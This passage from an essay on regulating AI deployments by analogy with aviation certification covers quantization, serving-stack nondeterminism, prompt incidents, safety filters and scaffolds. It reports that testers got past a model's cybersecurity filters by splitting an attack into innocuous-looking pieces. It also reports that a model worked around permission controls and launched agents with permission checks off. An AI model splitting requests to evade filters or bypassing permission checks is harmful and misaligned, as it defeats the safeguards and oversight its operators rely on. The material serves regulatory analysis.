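If a regulator adopted aviation's division into minor and major changes, an 8-bit version would often be minor, and the developer could run an accepted test and file the results. A 4-bit version should probably count as major until tests of that file show otherwise. A version below about 3 bits, or one that a company has trained further to compensate for the rounding, is usually closer to a new design. These are starting assumptions, and a bad 8-bit conversion should not count as minor.

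A test could follow the margin method. Suppose the approval allows harmful answers to at most 1% of a set of representative prompts, and the original gives them to 0.6%. The compressed version stays within the limit if it turns harmless answers into harmful ones on at most 0.4% of prompts. If an assessor gives both versions 750 randomly chosen prompts and finds no such change, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.4%. This treats the original's 0.6% as exact, so a real test would need to allow for error in that figure.

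Counting harmful changes without subtracting improvements makes the test stricter than comparing two averages. The assessor should also try prompts that the original model only just refuses, and report those results separately because such prompts aren't representative. It would help to run the original twice on the same prompts and measure how often its answers differ, since otherwise the assessor might attribute ordinary variation to quantization.

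Dutta and colleagues recommend another measure, KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to each possible next token. In their tests it closely tracked the number of flips. It can detect a shift before any answer changes, and nobody has to judge the answers. But a regulator would have little basis for choosing a limit, because a given divergence might be harmless in a poem and serious in a drug dose.

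Companies also quantize models that other companies developed. *QUASAR* lists both Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and an NVIDIA release called Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4. If this quantization counted as a major change, NVIDIA would need something like a supplemental type certificate, as with fine-tuning. NVIDIA could compare the two versions itself because Meta published the weights. If a developer keeps its weights private, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own comparison or get access to both versions.

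## Serving stacks: how the same weights give different outputs

Two companies can run the same weights at the same precision and still return different answers to the same question, because of differences in the serving stack that runs the weights. Some of this variation is deliberate, and much of the rest is rounding error that roughly averages out. But serving stacks also have faults that make answers worse, and one kind can affect a single machine in a fleet of otherwise identical ones.

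### The path of one request

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of incidents in a working service, outlines the first steps in handling a chatbot request. A gateway receives the request, and a load balancer picks a healthy server with spare capacity. An inference engine on that server, such as the popular open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, loads the weights and runs the model.

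The serving software first adds the model's chat template to the text, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, because the model works on numbers. The software groups the request with other people's into a batch so that the graphics processors (GPUs) can read the weights from memory once for the whole batch. The GPUs do the arithmetic by running kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

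| Step | What can make the output differ |
|---|---|
| Routing | Servers have different settings |
| Chat template | A marker is missing or wrong |
| Tokenizer | The version doesn't match the model |
| Batching | The size of the batch changes the order of additions |
| Kernels | Rounding, software bugs or a faulty chip change the arithmetic |
| Sampling | The engine chooses at random, or uses the wrong settings |

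A mistake in an early step can affect every step after it. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced a drop in Gemma 3's score on school word problems to vLLM, which was omitting a special token that should begin the prompt. The weights were fine, but the model received a slightly different input from the one its developers intended.

### Deliberate randomness

Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 10%, the engine will write "Sydney" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the engine favors likely tokens. At temperature T, the engine raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 98.8%. At zero, the engine always picks the most probable token.

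This randomness is consistent with the approved design as long as the approval covers the temperature and similar settings. It also needn't prevent an inspector from repeating a test. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, SGLang has an option to give each request a seed. With deterministic mode on, the same input and seed always produce the same choice, even at temperatures above zero.

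Without such a mode, even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer twice.

### How other people's requests change an answer

As in training, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Horace He gives an extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025. Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
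- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer drops the 0.1 because it has too few digits to store it alongside such a large number. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also took eight numbers that should add up to zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

He argues that language models' usual kernels add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch. If so, the popular explanation for varying answers, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for these models. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, he got the same bits every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this. In its tests, the bits were identical whenever the GPU model, the software, the number format and the division of work between GPUs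 stayed the same, except with particular kernels for unpacking quantized weights.

Outputs differ mainly because the batch size varies. When a server is busy, each core can do all the additions for one part of one request's result. When the server is quiet, that would leave cores idle, so a kernel may split a single sum among several cores and then add their partial totals. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 500, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. One core adding them in order gets 500, because each small number is lost in rounding. Two cores get 500 from the first pair and 0.7 from the second, and these add up to 500.7, which rounds to 501.

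A server given the same set of requests would return the same answers. But users can't control who else is using the service, so the answers they see vary for no apparent reason.

Tiny differences can change a model's output when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the next word was either "know" or "have". One setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another put "have" just ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that point.

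Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times. He set the temperature to zero, which should have produced the same answer every time, but got 80 different answers. They all matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", though neither version is unsafe.

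Changes in load can affect final answers as well as wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on SGLang, and the final answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school word problems, or 2.5%.

### The cost of identical answers

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of the batch's size, the other requests in it, or the request's own position. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers in He's test were identical.

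The deterministic kernels were also slower. Generating 1,000 short answers from a smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with He's improvement to one kernel. SGLang's developers soon reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, though they still recommended their deterministic mode mainly for debugging. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server's total output fell by 56% when one request that needed a deterministic answer was added to ten that did not, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

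Later methods add much less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) uses a weaker property called position invariance, where a request's output doesn't depend on its place in the batch or on the other requests, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. An engine can therefore keep many of its fast kernels if it pads batches to a standard shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape, and reports that this added 5.4% to 6.9% to the time vLLM needed, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

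Xin and colleagues found that the batch can also affect the result when every kernel is batch-invariant, because the engine may choose a different kernel as the batch grows, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Their system fixes those choices in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary engines, while the engines' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. To run that fast, the system had to be tuned for each kind of traffic, and with settings tuned for the wrong kind it could take more than four times as long.

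The developer of DeepSeek-V4 has gone further and built batch-invariant kernels into both training and serving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the loss of speed as minimal. The people who built these systems reported all these figures, but the results still make it hard to argue that repeatable answers are too slow for a regulator to require, at least on a server set aside for testing.

A regulator could use bit-for-bit agreement to compare machines with the same hardware and software. It couldn't expect exact agreement between two providers with different GPUs, or from one provider before and after an engine update, so it would need to set a tolerance for those comparisons.

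### Harm or noise

To measure how much the setup matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP32 uses 32.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME), BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
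|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and their long outputs give near-ties more chances to occur. For the first model, the length of an answer to the same AIME problem also had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The paper's headline claim that accuracy can vary by up to 9% and length by 9,000 tokens comes from these figures. They are standard deviations, which measure typical distance from the average, so the gap between the best and worst setups could be larger.

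A variation of 9 points amounts to about three of AIME's 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Rounding apparently made this model's results at temperature zero about as variable as random sampling would.

A regulator has more reason to care whether some setups are worse on average. To test this, Yuan and colleagues turned on random sampling, ran each AIME problem many times and compared the average scores of six setups. The standard deviation between setups was as high as 1.9 points with 16 runs per problem, but below 0.9 points for every model with 64 runs. Sampling alone could explain that spread, since a model with a 50% chance on each problem would vary by about 1.1 points over 64 runs. For the model with the 9-point variation, the spread after 64 runs was larger in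 FP32 than in BF16. So the variation looks like noise around roughly the same average. The evidence covers only mathematics and fairly small models, and it doesn't rule out small but real differences.

This noise can still matter. A doctor who asks a question once can't average the answer with 63 others. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask repeatedly. If load and sampling give a borderline request a 2% chance of getting past the model's refusal each time, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With temperature zero and batch-invariant kernels, all 100 attempts would give the same result.

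Computing in 32 bits removes most of the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This was nearly as stable as using 32 bits throughout and needed 34% less memory. For an approval test, it may be simpler to run every question many times and report the average with its margin of error.

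### Three faults at Anthropic

Some differences between servers make answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail three bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Start | What happened | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
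| Output corruption | August 25 | A wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare | Some requests to three models, for four to nine days |
| Token selection | Late August | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

The routing fault was small at first but grew after Anthropic made a routine load-balancing change on August 29. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Each server may have been working as configured, in which case an inspector checking the servers one by one would have found no fault.

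The second fault was easier to recognize. A user who wrote in English might see a Thai or Chinese word in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected only servers with TPUs, AI chips designed by Google.

The third bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. The software calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to 32 bits, so two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes didn't. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround. That exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut could return completely wrong results, but only with certain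 batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic blamed the problem on infrastructure bugs alone, so hashing the approved weights would probably have found nothing wrong. Its ordinary tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling their complaints apart from normal variation and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

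A fault like the first is hard to find by testing the whole service. Suppose it affects 0.8% of requests and reduces accuracy on those from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.32 percentage points. An assessor comparing the service before and after the fault would need roughly 250,000 questions each time to detect this drop reliably. If the assessor could send questions directly to the faulty group of servers, a few dozen would probably be enough. This is a good reason to check parts of a deployment separately, even though every part runs the same model.

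Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems serving users. Such testing resembles aircraft maintenance more than design approval.

### Silent errors in serving software

Similar faults occur in the open-source engines that many other companies use. Gu and colleagues collected 90 reports of silent errors in two of these engines, vLLM and SGLang. In these cases, the engine kept running and returned text that looked normal but was wrong or worse than it should have been.

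In one case, vLLM lowered Gemma 3's score on a common-sense test by nearly 30% compared with a trusted reference engine. On an arithmetic problem about a sandwich order, the reference engine produced the correct total of $29, while vLLM produced $100. Most of Gemma 3's layers can use only a limited span of the preceding text, but one layer in six should be able to use all of it. A wrong setting had applied the limit to every layer, and developers took three months to find the error.

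Gu and colleagues attributed 30.6% of the errors to the engine's general code, 25.5% to its version of the particular model and 24.5% to kernels. The other 19.4% came purely from limited numerical precision. Their sample contains only reported problems, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

They separate bugs from ordinary rounding by comparing the engines' intermediate results. They divide the suspect engine's deviation by the gap between the trusted engine's own low-precision and 32-bit results. This ratio stayed near 1 and well below 1.5 for correct components, but ranged from 3.1 to 1,093 for faulty ones. A regulator could use a ratio like this as a tolerance for serving software, much as an aircraft drawing gives a tolerance for a hole, but would need access to the engine's internal results and a reference engine that everyone trusts.

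A decline in quality can also start outside the serving stack, in the product built around the model. When users complained about Claude Code again in early 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three product changes. The inference layer was unaffected. The complaints looked much the same as in 2025, so an investigator would need records from every layer to find the cause.

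### Faulty chips

All these faults came from software or settings, which engineers can copy to many machines at once. A faulty chip can make a single machine differ from the rest. A manufacturing flaw or wear may occasionally make a processor get a calculation wrong without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The affected machine can have the same weights, software and settings as its neighbors, so it is the closest parallel to the Alaska Airlines 737 that left the factory without its bolts.

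A hash check is a poor way to find a faulty chip, because the stored file is intact and the faulty circuit may play no part in computing the hash. The chip may fail only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures, so it can pass a short test after installation. If it spoils one request in 10,000, an operator who tests 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Large models run across many chips at once, so one bad chip can affect every request its group handles.

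Repeatable arithmetic makes the search much easier. An operator can send the same requests, in the same batches, to two machines with the same hardware and software. If their outputs differ by even one bit, something is wrong, and a third machine can show which of the two is probably at fault. Without repeatable arithmetic, the operator might dismiss the difference as rounding. DeepSeek-V4's developer says it made training deterministic for a similar reason, to help engineers track down hardware and software problems.

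Operators would have to repeat these checks, since a chip that works today may fail next year. They are therefore closer to the "condition for safe operation" part of an airworthiness certificate than to a comparison with the approved design. The remedy is also physical, because somebody has to find the bad chip and take it out of service, whereas OpenAI could roll back a sycophantic model for everyone centrally.

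### The endpoint as the unit

If software, settings and hardware all affect the output, a regulator needs a name for the combination that a customer reaches. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose "endpoint", meaning one provider's address for calling a model, observed at a particular time. Their definition also includes the model variant, technical interface, amount of text accepted, price, speed and reliability.

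The study covered open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using AI Ping data from the last quarter of 2025. AI Ping is a service that sends customers' requests to different providers. It listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1.

Prices for popular models were mostly close to the developer's own, but other features varied considerably. Some providers accepted much shorter texts than others. Some responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of more than a million calls, while others approached 5% with less traffic, though Li and colleagues don't publish their threshold for "slow". For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among providers raised average output speed by about 90% over using the developer's service directly. Several models also began responding faster between the first and last weeks of the data.

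Some of these differences affect safety. If an application cuts the start of a long medical conversation to fit an endpoint that accepts less text, it may remove the patient's mention of an allergy. Li and colleagues also found endpoints that reported success but returned an empty reply when a request had failed. A carelessly written application that uses a model to screen messages could take that empty reply to mean the model found no problem.

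Li and colleagues did not establish that the providers' answers were equally good, or even that endpoints with the same model name ran the same weights. They note that a provider may quantize or fine-tune a model, add safety layers or change its default settings without changing the name. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that the choice of provider matters. Their results support treating endpoints as different services, but provide little evidence about which ones are safer.

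The endpoint resembles an individual aircraft in that somebody configures it, maintains it and can be responsible for its condition. Anthropic's 2025 faults show that the choice of endpoint can matter even when the model comes from one developer. Claude was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, but the output corruption and token-selection bugs affected only Anthropic's own service. However, one endpoint can have thousands of machines behind it. During the routing fault, two people calling the same address for the same model could reach servers with different settings, so approving the endpoint wouldn't have removed the need to check the machines.

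## System prompts, safety filters and scaffolding

Serving faults change a model's answers by accident, but companies also change them deliberately, without changing the weights, when they rewrite the system prompt, adjust the safety filters or build a different scaffold. Different people control these three layers, which can all change much faster than an aircraft design.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | How quickly it can change |
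|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The deployer, though users can often add instructions | Within minutes |
| Safety filters | Whoever hosts the model, often its developer | Minutes to turn one off, weeks or months to retrain one |
| Scaffold | The deployer, or a user who installs one | More than twice a day for popular coding tools |

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude and also deploys it in its own app, but a bank that builds a chatbot on Claude writes its own system prompt. People who download a model's weights and run it themselves control all three layers.

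### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In May and July 2025 it published replies that xAI had to disown, and both times xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok answered a request to confirm a baseball player's salary with a discussion of violence against white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that somebody had changed the reply bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours, and xAI reversed the change.

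xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had got around it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Boeing also had a procedure for recording the removal of a door plug, which didn't help when nobody created the record.

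The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI updated code upstream of the bot and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. xAI then ran experiments to find the cause and blamed three lines of the instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

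xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by the news site afaqs. That is probably right about why the behavior changed that night. But none of the three lines asked for antisemitism, and another model might have followed them without producing any. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, wasn't surprised by the posts, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. He made the point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). So the July incident was a fault in the configuration, but it was also evidence about the weights. A regulator could have looked for the weakness beforehand by testing the model with a range of careless but plausible prompts.

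### How prompts change refusals

A system prompt can make a model refuse more often, or it can make the model better at telling harmful requests from safe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates these effects in 13 models, using two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. In their standard form, the measures are:

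- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

The prompts affected the criterion more than discriminability. The criterion averaged 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing and 0.553 with prompts that favored answering, and it was higher with the latter in all 13 models. For discriminability, the only significant differences were between averages of about 2.3 and 2.5. Prompt type explained about 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors did not explain, and 8% for discriminability.

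If a model's d′ stayed at 2.4 while its criterion fell from 0.553 to 0.302, it would refuse about 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe requests instead of 4%. A stricter prompt therefore makes a model somewhat safer but less useful, and a regulator who tests the model with a single prompt measures only one balance between the two.

A system prompt can sometimes make a model much safer while causing few extra refusals of safe requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless. Adding Anthropic's claude.ai prompt raised this to 99.53%, eliminating about ten in eleven harmful responses. Refusals of safe requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it counted as harmful discouraged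 drug use but included too much practical detail. Still, a company that builds on Fable 5.1 without writing safety instructions gets the same weights without this protection.

Adding a sentence about safety can also backfire by replacing one kind of false answer with another. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested four models that could use tools to look up records. When told to always prioritize user privacy and data security, all four more often refused by citing a policy that didn't apply to the record. Without that instruction, they tended to claim falsely that there was no data.

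### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos directly. Mythos's filters allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Fable's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activations and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable also redirects some biology requests, usually to Claude Opus 5.

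A customer who calls Fable may therefore get an answer from different weights, and the switch can happen partway through a task. In one test, teams of Fable agents rebuilt computer programs, with Opus 5 as the substitute. Opus 5 completed fewer than 1% of the turns, but at least one turn in 72% of the attempts. An approval of Fable would also have to cover the substitute models. Anthropic found that the substitutes made the whole system slightly less aligned on several measures, though they were less capable of giving dangerous help.

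The filters make a large difference to what the public can do. With its cybersecurity safeguards off, Mythos produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic published no equivalent score for Fable. The filters triggered throughout Fable's cybersecurity tests, so the company concluded that it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The gap is smaller in ordinary work: on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%.

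It seems best to treat Fable and Mythos as one type with two approved configurations. There is a case for two types, because they pose different risks and Anthropic gives different people access to them, but much of the evidence is about weights they share, and a flaw in those weights would affect both. The FAA did something similar when it approved the 737-8 by amending a type certificate that already covered older 737s. Both configurations could rely on the same tests of the weights, and each would need its own tests with its filters running.

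The filters would then be part of Fable's approved design, because without them the public would have something close to Mythos. Testers from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the filters, but they never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, they split an attack into pieces that each looked educational or defensive. Four of those sessions produced an exploit after a weaker model supplied the dangerous steps. Anthropic's policy allows each request they made to Fable in this way, so approving Fable as a complete system wouldn't have ruled out this use of it.

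Anthropic also changes the filters of models it has already released. Fable's predecessor, Fable 5, launched in June 2026 with the same arrangement of shared weights and rerouted requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September, Anthropic had updated Fable 5's biology filters, and the new ones interrupted harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than the originals. An approval tied to the original filters would have lapsed within three months, and a regulator would want to know whether the new filters still caught the dangerous questions.

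### Testing with the filters off

Anthropic turned the safeguards off for its cybersecurity tests to find out what the weights can do. It also lets some outside evaluators test versions without harmlessness training. These tests are reasonable because someone might steal the weights or find a way around the filters, but they don't measure the system that most customers use.

Tests with the filters on can mislead in the other direction. On a test of computer use, Fable scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, so its overall score partly measures the filters. Anthropic measured the harmless-response rates above without the extra filters that customers' requests normally pass through. The system card gives the configuration for each set of results, and a certificate would have to do the same.

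### What a scaffold does

A model on its own only turns text into more text. To let it fix a bug, a scaffold sends it a description of the problem and a list of tools. The model might write a request to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. After receiving an error message, the model might write a request to change a file, and the loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or reaches a limit.

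A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks can exceed that limit. When this happens, a scaffold can stop, delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. It can also keep notes that the model wrote earlier.

The scaffold also determines what the model can access. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested coding agents on public software bugs. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) In early runs, the agents had web access and fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Those runs largely measured copying rather than programming, so the researchers discarded them and cut off the network.

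Models sometimes get around a scaffold's restrictions. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos worked around broken permission controls, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but at that rate a company with a million outputs a day could have up to 100 of them daily. A regulator would therefore need to test a scaffold's controls with the model they are meant to restrain.

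### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best result as 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

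| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the visible notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

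OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

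Both of Astra's scores are useful. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The other score is closer to what customers get, since OpenAI says it retains reasoning and uses compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

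A regulator who wanted to know whether a model had a dangerous ability would need to test it with the best scaffold available, since tests with the Standard harness alone would have badly underestimated Astra. But the better scaffold is harder to inspect, because it preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize can't read.

### How much scaffolds matter elsewhere

The effect varies widely in other comparisons. Tools for cropping and analyzing images raised Fable's score on a test of reading specialized charts from 42.6% to 86.2%. They made almost no difference on a test of professional PDF documents, where Fable scored 85.4% without them and 85.1% with them.

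The choice of scaffold can affect programming scores even for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Its scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The lowest of these is for Opus 4, and the two for Opus 4.5 differ by less than a point. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a different programming test, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one scaffold and 55.4% with another.

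Many such comparisons run each combination once, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from luck. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. They therefore tested seven models in three popular scaffolds and repeated some of the runs without changing anything. These are the percentages of tasks that four of the models completed on their larger set, with repeated runs shown separately:

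| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7, 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7, 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5, 70.3 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9, 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Claude Code gives a model long instructions and many tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives it a single tool for running commands. Averaged over these four models, the two scaffolds' scores differed by 0.2 points. On a separate set of 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

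There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A scaffold that works well with one model can work badly with another.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement. The result was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on a web-browsing test, although the second estimate is very uncertain. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points.

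A scaffold seems to matter most when it lacks something the task requires, such as memory in a long game or a way to enlarge part of a chart. Once every scaffold provides the essentials, they may differ mainly in how many tokens the model uses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and half as many with Pi, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with each of the three scaffolds tested.

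All these studies measured whether agents completed their tasks. Two scaffolds with equal scores could still differ in how often they let an agent delete the wrong files.

### Limits, supplements and installed equipment

Operating limitations are a good model for the parts of a configuration that a regulator can count or switch on and off. An approval could require that the filters stay on, limit an agent to 50 tool calls per task, and bar it from accessing payment systems.

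Approved ranges work less well for prompts. Engineers can test an aircraft at its heaviest and lightest approved weights and have good reason to expect it to be safe in between. Prompts have no comparable order. The lines xAI blamed in July look fairly mild, but nobody could say that they lay between two prompts it had already tested.

A supplemental type certificate would suit a company that sells a scaffold for other developers' models. The results for OpenCode support testing each pairing, even if the model and the scaffold each work well separately. But popular coding scaffolds have more than two releases a day, and no regulator could examine them all. Most releases could probably count as minor changes. Liu and Han mention a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold that found no significant improvement in its score, although token use nearly doubled. A release that let an agent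 send emails without asking should count as major even if the score stayed the same.

Tools that users connect are more like equipment that people bring aboard. US rules let the airline determine which portable electronic devices won't interfere with navigation or communications, so the FAA doesn't approve each passenger's tablet. Deployers could sort tools in a similar way, with light checks for a calculator and stricter ones for anything that can spend money. The comparison is imperfect because a passenger's tablet isn't connected to the flight controls, whereas the text a tool returns goes straight into the model's input and may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

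### Too many configurations to list

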